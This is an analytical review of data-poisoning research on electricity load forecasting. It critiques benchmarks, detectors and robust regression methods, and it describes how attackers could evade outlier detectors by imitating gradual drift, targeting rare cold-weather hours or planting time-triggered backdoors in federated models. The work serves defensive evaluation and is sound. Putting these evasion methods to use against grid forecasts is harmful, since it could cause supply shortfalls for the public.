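Researchers have no confirmed case of poisoning to study, so they create their own. They alter some values in a real data history, train a forecasting model on it and measure how much worse the model forecasts. They know exactly which values they altered but much less about the rest, and if they treat all the rest as correct, the faults, outages and storms already in the record can distort the results.

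### The 2018 benchmark

Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, used public data from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2012. They tested four types of model:

- multiple linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs
- support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set tolerance
- an artificial neural network
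- fuzzy interaction regression, which gives each coefficient a range instead of a single value

The researchers multiplied randomly chosen load values by random factors. Each model then forecast a whole year using that year's actual temperatures, so errors in weather forecasts did not affect the results. Support vector regression was the most robust, closely followed by linear regression, and fuzzy regression was the least robust. None of the four models gave satisfactory forecasts when the attack was large.

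A follow-up by Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, gives detailed figures for the same competition data and the same style of attack. The models trained on 2005 and 2006 and forecast 2007. The last column shows a new model that gives less weight to hours far from an initial fit:

| Hours altered | Change in load | MAPE, linear regression | MAPE, support vector regression | MAPE, new weighted model |
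|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.22% | 6.31% | 5.38% |
| 5% | +50% on average | 5.31% | 6.26% | 5.24% |
| 40% | +50% on average | 17.41% | 6.91% | 5.27% |
| 40% | −50% | 20.93% | 14.70% | 6.22% |
| 70% | +50% on average | 32.52% | 19.77% | 9.58% |
| 90% | +50% on average | 41.98% | 37.25% | 32.14% |

Simple arithmetic explains most of the linear regression column. Least squares fits the average load for given inputs $x$. If the attacker picks hours at random, that average becomes

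$$E[L' \mid x] = (1 + k\,\bar p)\; E[L \mid x]$$

where $L$ is the true load, $L'$ the altered load, $k$ the share of hours altered and $\bar p$ the average change. Halving the load in 40% of hours gives a factor of $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, so forecasts should come out about 20% too low. The measured error was 20.93%.

These experiments alter so much of the history because, by the same formula, raising a random 1% of hours by 50% would raise the forecasts by only 0.5%, which is hard to see next to an ordinary error of about 5%.

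### "Original and uncontaminated" data

In their 2022 paper, Luo and colleagues describe the competition data before their attack as "original and uncontaminated". They do not describe removing or labelling any faults, outages or storms already in the data, although they note that several winners of load-forecasting competitions had looked for outliers and cleaned the data before forecasting.

Their results without an attack suggest that the data are not so simple. Linear regression had an average error of 7% across 18 of the 20 zones, but 16% in zone 4 and 139% in zone 9. An average above 100% almost always means that in some hours the model forecast more than twice the recorded load. A closed factory, an outage, a load transfer or a meter fault could explain those hours. The paper explains only that the model works for residential zones, which do not include zones 4 and 9.

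In zone 9, poisoning improved the forecasts. When the researchers cut the recorded load in 70% of the training hours by an average of 30%, the error of linear regression fell from 139% to 118%, probably because the original forecasts were much too high and the attack lowered them.

Zones 2 and 3 are also odd because each of the five models in the follow-up had the same MAPE in both, to two decimal places, and almost the same MAPE in zone 7. Multiplying every load in a series by a constant doesn't change MAPE, so the three zones may contain one curve at different scales. Someone may have split a combined total by fixed shares, or copied a file by mistake.

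Published descriptions of the data are also inconsistent. *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method* (Jiao, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes loads from 20 "power stations" between January 2004 and June 2008, which is four and a half years. Luo and colleagues describe three and a half years of data from 20 zones and their total. Jiao and colleagues' account of the data mentions adding up the loads and averaging readings from 11 weather stations, but no cleaning. The abstract of the 2018 benchmark doesn't mention any either, though abstracts rarely cover data preparation.

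These problems hardly affect the benchmark's main finding. If 0.5% of the hours in a two-year history were already wrong, about 88 hours would be affected, whereas a 40% attack alters 7,008. The researchers also focused on the total of all 20 zones, where a fault in one zone matters less.

When Luo and colleagues raised the load in every hour by an average of only 2.5%, all five models forecast better than they had without an attack, probably because the original models had forecast slightly too little for 2007. The error of linear regression fell from 5.22% to 5.09%, and that of the new weighted model from 5.38% to 5.07%. A change in error of a few tenths of a percentage point is therefore weak evidence of whether the training data were correct.

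### Scattered hours and long faults

The benchmark's altered hours also look quite different from most natural corruption. When a researcher picks hours independently, an unbroken run of altered hours has an average length of

$$\frac{1}{1-k}$$

which is 1.7 hours if 40% of the history is altered. A frozen data link or a switching event can last for days. The random factors also change from hour to hour, so the load curve becomes jagged, while a lost phase lowers every reading by a similar share.

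Routine screening would catch some of these changes. In one of the follow-up's tests, the changes averaged +50%, with a standard deviation of 150%. About 16% of the altered hours would have negative load, unless the researchers truncated the distribution, which they do not mention. With 70% of hours altered, that is about 11% of the history. EIA's simplest rule flags every negative value, so a company using it would never train on those hours.

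The new weighted model did best in that test, where the changes to the data were crudest. Its error was 6.59%, compared with 28.25% when the standard deviation was only 25%. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the balance between raised and lowered loads.

A later paper on robust regression builds the contrast between good and bad data into its theory. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* assumes that

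$$\{i : e_i \neq 0\} \cap \{i : z_i \neq 0\} = \varnothing$$

where $e_i$ is ordinary noise in sample $i$ and $z_i$ is the error of an outlier. No sample can have both. In one of the paper's main simulations, the false values lie on average 12 standard deviations of the ordinary noise away from the truth. Real grid data have no such gap. PJM's load on Christmas Eve 2022 was far from normal but correct, and a meter that reads 3% low is wrong but looks normal.

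Besides random changes, Jiao and colleagues tested a "ramping" attack, which is harder to separate from natural causes. It raises the load steadily over several hours and then lets it fall back. At 2% per hour, a 24-hour attack would peak at 24% above the true load. A cold front can produce a similar rise as heaters switch on, so a detector trained to flag this pattern might also flag genuine weather effects.

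### Attacks that get past a detector

In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) attacked forecasting models protected by an outlier detector. The attack still corrupted the forecasts of both linear regression and a neural network, again on the 2012 competition data. According to Agah and colleagues, it worked when it altered the load, the temperature, or both. Changing both could defeat checks like Sobhani's.

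The abstract of Liang's study doesn't say whether the researchers removed or labelled existing faults. This could affect the result, because many detectors set their limits from the variation in the data. Suppose the normal differences between recorded and expected load have a standard deviation of 2%, and a detector flags anything beyond three standard deviations, or 6%. If 0.5% of hours also contain old errors of 50%, half of them upward and half downward, the standard deviation becomes

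$$\sqrt{0.995 \times 2^2 + 0.005 \times 50^2} \approx 4.1\%$$

and the limit rises to about 12%. An attacker could now change values by twice as much without being flagged. A researcher who cleaned the data first would find the detector much stronger than one who did not.

Newer studies have moved further from random multipliers. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) studies models that take load as input and recommend how much each power station should generate. The attack changes the load in the training data within a bound chosen to avoid detection, which makes the test more realistic but also puts the altered values closer to ordinary errors and weather effects.

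*Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) studies buildings that train a shared model. Each building trains a copy on its own data and sends only the parameters to a server, which averages them. Poisoning raised the shared model's error by up to 131%, so an error of 5% would become about 11.6%. Backdoors triggered at chosen hours of the day raised local errors by up to 48%.

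Sievers and colleagues compared random changes with changes designed by a neural network, keeping both within the same limits. The designed changes consistently did more damage. Experiments with random changes, like the 2018 benchmark, may therefore understate the damage a skilled attacker could do, even if they alter an unrealistic share of the history. Sievers and colleagues altered only the energy readings, so comparing the readings with the weather might still reveal some of the changes.

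### Looking for long runs of false data

Hong, who also worked on the 2018 benchmark, has said that academic research underestimates how big a challenge data quality is in practice. In a study with Yue and Wang, he tried to detect attacks that alter long runs of data. Existing outlier detectors can miss such attacks.

Long runs are difficult because many detectors look for sudden jumps. One common measure is the second difference:

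$$d_t = L_{t+1} - 2L_t + L_{t-1}$$

If a feeder drops from 10 to 6 MW for six hours and then returns to 10 MW, $d_t$ is −4 in the last hour before the drop and +4 in the first hour at 6 MW. It is +4 in the last hour at 6 MW and −4 in the first hour back at 10 MW. In the four hours in between, it is zero, even though the load is still 4 MW below its earlier level. Jiao and colleagues describe an earlier method by Yue that combined this measure with upper and lower limits on the load and a technique that turns stretches of the curve into symbols, which makes unusual sequences easier to find.

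Yue and colleagues proposed two versions of their detector in 2019. They report that the hybrid version found more of the altered data and raised considerably fewer false alarms than the other. But a frozen link, a switching event or three days of load shedding can also leave a long run of wrong values in the record. A detector's number of false alarms therefore depends on how the researchers count alarms for natural events.

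### 264 alarms, half of them "false"

Suppose a three-year history already contains wrong values in 0.5% of its 26,304 hours (132 hours), about the share that the filters flagged in the US hourly demand record. A researcher then alters another 1% (263 hours) and runs a detector that finds every old error and half of the altered hours.

The detector raises 264 alarms, all for wrong values. But the researcher has a list of only the altered hours, and so counts 132 alarms as correct and 132 as false.

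Whether that is unfair depends on the detector's purpose. For someone investigating an intrusion, an alarm about a broken meter really is a false lead. For a modeller who wants wrong values out of the training data, it is a success. Without labels for the old errors, the study can't report either result properly. It also can't distinguish the detector from two very different ones:

| Detector | Altered hours flagged | Old errors flagged | Correct readings flagged | Alarms the study counts as correct |
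|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 132 | 132 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 132 | 0 | 132 | 50% |
| C | 132 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Detectors A and B get the same score. If the modeller deletes every flagged hour, A removes 264 wrong values, while B removes 132 wrong values and 132 correct ones, possibly including the coldest evenings of all three years. Detector C gets a perfect score but leaves every old error in the data. A researcher who tunes a detector to reduce its "false" alarms could turn A into C and make it less useful for cleaning.

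Large attacks hide this problem. If the researcher alters 40% of the hours and detector A again finds half of them, about 97.6% of its alarms count as correct, because the altered hours far outnumber the old errors. If the researcher alters only 0.1%, or 26 hours, the figure falls to about 9%, even though the detector still finds half of the altered hours.

Cleaning the data before the attack also changes the detector's score. Without the old errors, detector A would raise 132 alarms, all of them correct. A company that bought it because of that result and ran it on an uncleaned archive might find that broken meters caused half of its alarms.

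### When data preparation looks like robustness

Data preparation can also decide which forecasting model appears best. *Fair Benchmarking in Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Xing and Kaheh, 2026) compared five types of model at Brunel University of London. With identical data preparation, models built from decision trees did well and neural networks designed for sequences did badly. Xing and Kaheh then retrained one of those networks, a long short-term memory (LSTM) model, on continuous windows of past hours without changing its design. Its root mean square error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large errors, fell to about a tenth of its previous value.

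The study covers input variables, scaling, time windows and the division into training and test periods, but not outlier removal or poisoning. Cleaning can still affect these steps. Xing and Kaheh's shared procedure scales every variable so that its lowest training value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If demand ranges from 5,000 to 15,000 MW, a forecast error of 500 MW is reported as 0.05. If a misplaced decimal point leaves a single reading of 150,000 MW in the training data, the same 500 MW error is reported as 0.0034, almost 15 times smaller.

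The published results may contain an effect of this kind. For an LSTM that looks back 168 hours, Xing and Kaheh report an RMSE of 0.00244 and an $R^2$, the share of variation the model explains, of 0.970. Together they imply that demand in the test period had a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.00244}{\sqrt{1-0.970}} \approx 0.014$$

on the model's scale. Hourly demand normally varies over much more of a range from 0 to 1. An extreme value in the training data could explain this, and so could a different scale in the second procedure. In the latter case, part of the tenfold improvement may come from the change of scale.

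In a poisoning study, readers could easily credit a model for what data cleaning did. After Luo and colleagues halved the load in 40% of hours, linear regression had an error of 20.93% and the new weighted model 6.22%. If another team repeated the attack but used a screening rule that happened to delete every altered hour before training, linear regression would train on the remaining 60% of the history, and its error would probably return to about 5.2%. Someone comparing the two papers might conclude that linear regression withstands poisoning better than a model designed to do so.

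A defence can also improve forecasts for reasons unrelated to the attack. Sievers and colleagues found that their defences sometimes improved baseline accuracy. One defence retrains the shared model on each building's own data, which could help because buildings differ. To find out how much of an improvement comes from protection against the attack, researchers have to run the same defence on unattacked data.

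The 2022 follow-up doesn't report forecast errors without an attack for one of its datasets, New England. With 70% of hours altered in that dataset, the weighted model had an error of 4.86%, compared with 19.06% for linear regression, but it isn't clear how much of the weighted model's error came from the attack.

### The same average error, different harm

All the errors in the benchmark's follow-up are annual averages, which can hide large misses in a few cold hours.

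Suppose an attacker can lower 1% of the training loads by 20%. If the attacker picks the hours at random, forecasts for every hour fall by about 0.2%, or 140 MW on an evening with 70,000 MW of demand. If the attacker picks the coldest hours instead, a flexible model could forecast 20% too low in similar cold, or 14,000 MW too low on the same evening. Each attack adds at most about 0.2 percentage points to the annual MAPE.

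Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are only a small part of what an attacker could try. They list slowly growing bias, changes to weather and calendar data, and attacks on peak periods as topics for further work. Slowly growing bias would look much like a drifting meter, and attacks on peak periods would look much like load shedding.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would start by labelling the natural events in the history. Outage logs, weather records, switching orders and maintenance reports can explain some of the odd values. The rest need their own "unexplained" label, because calling them normal would repeat the mistake of assuming the data is clean. If a public dataset lacks these records, researchers can at least list the hours that look wrong before they poison it.

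The test period needs the same treatment, because an outage there would make a model trained on lowered loads look more accurate. The Texas cuts could have had this effect. Zone 9 of the competition data may be an example.

If a history has too few labelled faults, researchers can add artificial ones, with rates and lengths taken from real records. These should include frozen values, missing hours, lost phases and load that moves between feeders. Artificial faults can't fully replace real ones, because they cover only the kinds that the researchers thought of. Attacks should be equally varied, affecting from less than 1% of hours upward and including long runs and changes to the coldest days.

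The researchers then need four versions of the history, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the cleaning. An invented example shows how the results might look:

| Training data | MAPE, whole year | MAPE, 20 coldest days |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no cleaning | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| No attack, cleaned | 5.4% | 11.0% |
| Attack, no cleaning | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Attack, cleaned | 5.6% | 11.5% |

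After the attack, cleaning lowers the annual error from 9.0% to 5.6%, but a study that reported only those figures would miss the harm cleaning does to forecasts for the coldest days. It raises the error on those days from 7.0% to 11.0% even without an attack, probably because it deletes real extremes. After cleaning, the attack adds only another 0.5 points to that error.

Researchers should clean all four versions with the same rules and settings, chosen without knowing which hours the attacker changed. The rules may still delete different hours from the attacked version, because false values can shift the rules' thresholds. The researchers should therefore publish how many altered hours, natural errors and correct extreme values the cleaning removed from each version.

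Twenty cold days are a small sample, and a single storm could determine the result. Repeating the attack with different random hours, as Luo and colleagues did ten times for each of their main settings, shows how much the result depends on which hours were altered, but not how the model would perform in another winter. To test that, researchers need histories from several regions and years, with at least one severe cold spell in the training data and another in the test period.

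## Forecasting models that discount outliers without asking their cause

If no single reading can change a forecasting model much, a broken meter and an intruder both do little harm, and forecasters don't have to trace thousands of flagged hours to their causes. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue for reducing a model's sensitivity in this way because detectors miss some false data and raise false alarms.

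The approach suits records like those from Alliander or the US balancing authorities, where the cause of most odd values is unknown. Its weakness is that it can also discount real peaks caused by storms.

### Huber's loss

Ordinary regression chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the gap between a recorded load and the fitted one. Squaring gives large gaps enormous influence, since a reading ten times as far from the curve adds a hundred times as much to the sum. The statistician Peter Huber proposed a loss that squares small residuals but grows in a straight line for large ones. *Boundary Defense against Cyber Threat for Power System Operation* (2019) gives it in this form:

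$$\rho(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & |r| \le c \\ c\left(|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}c\right) & |r| > c \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the residual, measured in units of the model's typical error, and $c$ is the threshold where the straight line begins. The slope of the loss determines how hard a reading pulls on the curve. Below the threshold the slope is $r$, so the pull grows with distance. Above it the slope stays at $c$, however far away the reading is. Dividing the slope by $r$ gives the weight that produces the same pull in ordinary least squares:

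$$w = \min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{|r|}\right)$$

Jiao and colleagues built a load forecasting model on this method. It uses the calendar and the temperature as inputs, and they fit it in four steps:

1. Fit the model by ordinary least squares and compute the residuals.
2. Take the median size of the residuals and divide it by 0.6745. This gives the scale unit, which equals the standard deviation if the errors follow a normal distribution.
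3. Divide each residual by the scale unit and calculate its weight, with $c = 1.345$.
4. Fit the model again with these weights, and repeat from step 2 until the coefficients stop changing.

If the median residual is 675 MW, the scale unit is about 1,000 MW. A reading 4,000 MW from the curve is four units away and gets a weight of 1.345/4, or about 0.34. The weight is the same for a meter fault, an attack and a storm peak, because it depends only on the distance.

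Using the median protects the scale unit from the kind of old errors that widened the outlier detector's limits in the previous section.

With a threshold of 1.345 and normally distributed errors, the method keeps 95% of the efficiency of least squares, so it needs only about 5% more data for the same precision. Even then, about 18% of readings, or roughly 1,560 hours a year, lie beyond the threshold, though most of them lose only a little weight.

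### Choosing how much to discount

Jiao and colleagues also tested a version that uses a fixed share of the data instead of a fixed threshold. If the forecaster sets the share at 20%, the method always reduces the weight of the 20% of hours with the largest residuals. On the 2012 competition data, this version had a much lower MAPE than the classic one when the attack altered many hours or changed them by a lot.

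The forecaster has to choose the share of readings to discount without knowing how much of the history is false. If the share is set at 20%, the method discounts a fifth of the readings even when all of them are correct. In a follow-up, *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression*, Jiao, Tang and colleagues (2022) estimated the contaminated share from the data and dropped that proportion of readings, again choosing those with the largest residuals. VandenHeuvel, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks*, also found that settings estimated from the data worked much better than fixed ones. They describe the main difficulty as removing as many outliers as possible while keeping enough clean data for the regression.

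Estimating the share of outliers doesn't identify their causes. If the estimate relies on large residuals, a winter with several severe storms can look more contaminated than a mild one.

### Luo's weighted model

The 2022 model by Luo and colleagues discounts distant readings far more sharply. They first fit a linear model by minimizing the sum of absolute residuals, which they call L1 regression. Each hour then gets the weight

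$$\beta_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\big|\,|r_i| - m\,\big|}{s}\right)$$

where $|r_i|$ is the size of the hour's residual, $m$ is the median size, and $s$ is the median distance of the sizes from $m$. Finally they fit a support vector regression with these weights, which penalizes residuals beyond its tolerance in proportion to their size. The inputs are the 289 calendar and temperature variables of a standard benchmark model, together with their squares.

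If ordinary errors follow a normal distribution, the two formulas give these weights:

| Distance from the initial fit (scale units) | Huber's weight | Luo's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.0002 |

A storm peak four scale units from the initial fit keeps a third of its weight under Huber's method but almost none under Luo's. Luo's formula gives the most weight to residuals of median size, so even a reading exactly on the curve gets less weight than one a scale unit away. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some readings nobody attacked may get small weights.

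The results support limiting the influence of outliers when the false values are few and large. With 5% of hours altered, raising the average change from +50% to +200% increased the MAPE of ordinary linear regression from 5.31% to 9.96%, while that of the weighted model stayed at 5.24%. On unattacked data, the weighted model was only slightly worse than linear regression, with an average error of 7.06% against 7.00% over 18 zones.

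Smaller changes can be harder to discount. When Luo and colleagues lowered the load in 40% of hours, the weighted model's error was 6.88% for a 20% reduction but 6.23% for a 60% reduction. A moderate change leaves the false reading close enough to the curve to keep some of its weight. Jiao and colleagues also found the benefit of robust fitting less obvious when the attack lowered loads, which they attribute to the smaller gap between false and true values. Attacks that lower loads are also the ones that could lead to shortages.

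Tang and colleagues similarly criticize methods that reduce the weight of outliers, because these methods deal with extremely high or low readings but may do nothing about a better disguised attack. They instead train a neural network on both original and deliberately altered examples. The network forecasts the next day's average load from the past week's hourly readings. Their tests insert false values into those readings after training, when the network is in use.

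The results are therefore evidence about evasion more than poisoning. The method could also make forecasts less accurate in extreme weather. A network trained on many false jumps in recent load, each followed by an ordinary day, may learn to rely less on recent load, even though a jump is a useful warning in a real cold snap.

### When most of the history is false

Every robust method fails if enough of the data is wrong. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* defines a method's breakdown point as the largest share of bad data at which it can still guarantee a small error in the estimated parameters. Beyond that share, an attacker may be able to move the estimate to any value.

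An average has a breakdown point of zero, because one false value, if large enough, can move it as far as an attacker likes. A median has a breakdown point of one half, so an attacker would have to corrupt about half the readings to do the same. If all 100 readings in a history are 10,000 MW and an attacker changes 40 of them to a million MW, the median stays at 10,000 MW, but changing 60 would raise it to a million MW.

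This failure occurs in Luo's experiments. The table gives the MAPE when the altered loads rise by 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 50%. "Bisquare" is a form of reweighted least squares that gives no weight to readings very far from the fitted values.

| Hours altered | Bisquare | L1 regression | Luo's weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.23% | 5.19% | 5.27% |
| 50% | 10.44% | 5.97% | 5.60% |
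| 60% | 21.93% | 10.35% | 5.81% |
| 70% | 29.19% | 20.56% | 9.58% |
| 80% | 35.27% | 31.18% | 19.28% |
| 90% | 40.97% | 39.62% | 32.14% |

L1 regression fits the median load for given inputs, so it goes wrong when that median is an altered value. With 70% of hours altered, about 11% of hours have loads below their true values, 30% are correct and 59% are too high. The median therefore falls among the inflated loads and should be about 22% too high, which is close to the measured error of 20.56%.

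The weighted model lasts longer partly because the false values in this test are scattered. If an attacker instead multiplied 70% of the loads by exactly 1.5, the false readings would form a consistent curve and the correct 30% would look like outliers. A wrong scaling constant that affected most of a history would do the same by accident. Without a second record, a model cannot tell that the smaller group is correct.

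Few intruders or faults would alter half of a national demand record, but they could alter most of the readings from rare conditions. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack* (2023) studies models that use Huber's loss and estimate the output for given inputs mainly from past cases with similar inputs. If a two-year hourly history has only 20 hours below 10°F, an attacker would need to alter 11 of them to control the majority. Those 11 hours are 0.06% of the record, far below any breakdown point calculated for the whole history.

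### Leverage

Cold readings also have unusual power in models that fit one curve to all the data. The leverage of a reading is the share of any change in it that carries over to the fitted value at the same point. If someone changes one reading by $\Delta$ and the modeller refits by least squares, the reading's residual changes by only

$$(1 - h)\,\Delta$$

where $h$ is the leverage, between 0 and 1. A reading with a leverage of 0.9 would pull the curve nine-tenths of the way towards itself and hide most of its own error.

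The invented winter from the section on Elliott has 90 ordinary days and two cold ones, at 10°F and 5°F, and demand rises faster below 20°F. In the model that allows for this faster rise, a day at 20°F has a leverage of about 0.03, compared with about 0.69 for the day at 5°F.

That makes a true reading at 5°F very informative. Suppose ordinary days scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. With both cold days in the history, the standard error of the extra increase in demand per degree is about 60 MW. Removing the 5°F day raises it to about 105 MW. No number of additional days above 20°F could replace that day's information about severe cold.

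A false reading there is damaging for the same reason. Suppose an attacker lowers the 5°F load by 5,000 MW, from 130,000 to 125,000 MW, and everything else is correct. The two methods then give approximately:

| | Least squares | Huber's method |
|---|---|---|
| False 5°F reading | 1,500 MW below the curve | 900 MW below the curve |
| Correct 10°F reading | 2,300 MW above the curve | 2,700 MW above the curve |
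| Weight of the false reading | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of the correct reading | 1 | 0.49 |
| Forecast for 0°F (true demand 136,000 MW) | 131,400 MW | 130,500 MW |

Here Huber's method does worse than least squares. The false reading pulls the curve so close to itself that the correct reading looks like the outlier. Huber's method then halves the weight of the correct reading, which moves the curve even closer to the false one. The 2025 paper on outlier detection calls this kind of mistake "swamping", in which outliers cause a method to misidentify good samples as bad.

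The opposite can happen with a straight-line model. It can't fit the accurate readings from two cold days, so both have large residuals. With both days in the training data, least squares forecasts about 126,000 MW for 0°F. Huber's method cuts their weights to roughly 0.24 and 0.16 and forecasts about 124,500 MW, almost the same as the 124,000 MW that results from deleting them. So whether a storm reading keeps its influence depends largely on the shape of the model, not on whether the reading is accurate.

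Statisticians have addressed leverage by examining the inputs as well as the residuals. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020) note in *Robust regression with covariate filtering* that several robust methods may fail when the inputs contain outliers, so they filter the inputs before applying Huber's method. *Adversarial robust weighted Huber regression* (2021) instead first calculates weights that reduce the effect of outlying inputs.

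These methods would help if someone had entered a temperature of 10°F as 100°F, but a correctly measured record low is also an outlying input. Filtering it out prevents a forged load on that day from skewing the model, but if the load is genuine, it also discards information about demand in severe cold.

### Errors on the coldest days

The case for discounting outliers without asking their cause depends on how well the models forecast when real extremes return. The load forecasting results don't show this. Luo and colleagues report MAPE and mean squared error only as averages over a whole test year. They plot a week in January 2007 as a "representative" example but give no separate error for peak hours or the coldest days. Jiao and colleagues also judge their model by its MAPE, and they don't mention peaks when they discuss its limits.

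On the total load of the competition data without an attack, Luo's weighted model had an annual MAPE only 0.16 percentage points higher than linear regression's. The published averages don't show which days account for the difference. If all of it came from the 20 coldest days, the weighted model would be almost 3 percentage points worse on those days. It could equally be better on them and slightly worse on the rest.

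Luo and colleagues could easily run the missing test, because they already have a forecast for every hour of the test year. They could sort the days by temperature and report the errors for the coldest and hottest ones. They could also publish the weights of the most extreme hours in the training data. They do show weights for two summer days, when many of the altered hours had weights close to zero, but readers can infer little from these about the weight given to an unaltered winter peak.

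### Protecting the storm hours

A defender of robust fitting can reply that storms need their own treatment. The forecaster could train a separate model for them, or exempt storm hours from the reduction in weight. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, take a step in this direction. Their model gives past cases more weight when their inputs resemble the conditions it has to forecast:

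$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{kj}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is a learned score for how relevant past case $i$ is to forecast $j$, and $\tau$ controls how selective the weighting is. Suppose the history has one cold day with a score of 2 and nine ordinary days with a score of 0. With equal weights, the cold day would get 10% of the total weight. It gets 45% with $\tau = 1$ and 86% with $\tau = 0.5$. This weighting preserves the influence of rare weather on the forecast, but if the load recorded for that cold day is false, the false value gains the same influence.

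Unlike the poisoning studies, Hu and colleagues set aside extreme days as a separate test set. The reported improvement is modest. On PJM data, their model had a mean squared error of 0.95, compared with 0.99 for the closest competitor. That difference is smaller than the stated uncertainties of about 0.1. For New England, the abstract reports a 22% reduction, but the results table lists 0.10 against 0.11, which is too small a difference even allowing for rounding. They didn't test the model on poisoned data.

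They also had to decide which days were extreme, a boundary they say is unknown in practice. Their rule compares each day's load curve with those of the seven days before and after. It labels a day extreme if its average difference from them is more than three standard deviations above the average for the window. Because the rule uses only load, it could also label a day of load shedding or a day of badly forged data as extreme. It might miss a long cold spell such as Fern, because load was also high on the neighbouring days.

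Choosing the protected hours by temperature would be safer, because an attacker who changed only the load data could not affect which hours qualify. A forecaster could protect every hour below 10°F, or every hour after a drop of 20°F in half a day, whatever the load was. However, a false load reading in a protected hour would still keep its full weight. So would the Texas readings from February 2021, even though load shedding had pushed them far below demand.

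The forecaster therefore has to check the load in the protected hours before giving them full weight. This is much less work than investigating every odd value. The 20 coldest days of a year contain 480 hours, and an analyst could compare the load in those hours with generation, outage logs and the records of individual utilities.

Refitting the model with a different cold day left out each time can show which readings to check first. In the example with the false 5°F reading, least squares forecasts 131,400 MW for a day at 0°F. The forecast rises to 136,000 MW without the false reading and falls to about 129,300 MW without the correct 10°F reading. These large changes show that the forecast depends on two readings that don't fit together, but not which one is false. To determine that, someone would have to find another record of the load on those two days.

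## Whether the shape of the data can reveal an attack

Finding a second record of a suspicious reading takes work, and sometimes no second record exists. Checking would be much easier if altered data had a recognizable shape.

The US National Security Agency published guidance on protecting AI data with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and cyber agencies from the UK, Australia and New Zealand (NSA, 2025). The agencies distinguish poisoning from data drift, a change over time in the statistical properties of a model's inputs. They consider drift more likely when the change is gradual, and an attempt to compromise the model more likely when it is abrupt and dramatic.

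They also advise developers to remove suspicious data points with anomaly detection before training, and to clean the data again before every new training run.

### Why the rule is reasonable

The agencies' main reason is that attackers often want to make large, quick changes to a model's behaviour. A slow attack also requires months of access, with a risk of discovery each day. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies advise people who collect data from websites to make poisoning harder by increasing how long an attacker would have to control the content.

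A sudden change is also easier to investigate than a gradual one. If load drops at 2:10 p.m. on a Tuesday, an investigator knows which minutes of the access logs to read first, whereas a decline spread over six months gives no such starting point.

The rule describes only what is "more likely", and the agencies wrote it for monitoring models deployed in many industries. In some of those industries, innocent changes may be slow. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) gives the example of customers' tastes, which change over time and gradually make a recommendation system less accurate.

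But the agencies' own list of causes of drift includes sudden ones. One is a change of units, such as from miles to kilometres. On the grid, software might start storing the energy used in each quarter-hour instead of the average power. A steady load of 10 MW would then appear as 2.5, a drop of 75% between two readings. Another listed cause is a company merger, which can create new data access patterns that an AI system might mistake for a security threat.

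### Sudden and slow changes on the grid

Electricity data contain many sudden changes that no attacker caused. During the first load shedding in Texas in 2021, recorded load fell by about 7,900 MW in 24 minutes. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's load rose by about 44,900 MW in 17 hours. The 2020 lockdowns reduced demand within weeks, and the reduction lasted much longer than a typical outage.

Other innocent changes happen slowly. PJM's forecast for January 2026 included about 2,000 MW for a year of load growth, or 1.4% of the previous winter's record peak. New data centers can add to that growth, while rooftop solar panels gradually lower the midday load that the grid's meters record. Meters can also drift slowly out of calibration.

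Attacks can be either as well:

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | Load shedding (−7,900 MW in 24 minutes); cold front (+44,900 MW in 17 hours) | Load growth (about 1.4% in a year); rooftop solar; a drifting meter |
| Deliberate | Random hours multiplied by random factors, as in the 2018 benchmark | Recorded load lowered by a further 0.5% each week |

Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the chart's time scale. The "ramping" attack that Jiao and colleagues tested raises load by 2% per hour, which looks smooth on an hourly chart and abrupt on a monthly one. PJM's load during Elliott rose faster, by an average of 3% of its starting level per hour, although part of this was the ordinary rise from early morning to evening.

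### Attacks that imitate drift

Korycki and Krawczyk study models that keep learning as new data arrive. They distinguish several ways in which the data can change. In a sudden drift, such as when a sensor breaks, the old pattern stops and a new one begins. In what they call an incremental drift, the data move steadily from the old pattern to the new one. The weight of the new pattern at time $j$ is

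$$\alpha_j = \frac{j - t_1}{t_2 - t_1}$$

where the change starts at $t_1$ and ends at $t_2$.

An attacker could use the same schedule to lower recorded load by 10% over 20 weeks. On evenings with a true load of 10,000 MW, recorded load would be 9,950 MW after one week, 9,750 MW after five weeks and 9,000 MW after 20, a drop of about 7 MW a day. A screening rule that compares each reading with the median of the last 20 days would not detect this, because the median would fall along with the readings.

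They use "gradual" for a third pattern, in which old and new data alternate and the new data become more frequent. An attacker could imitate this by altering one evening in the first week, two in the second, and so on. The whole record would then change slowly, even though each altered evening differed sharply from the one before.

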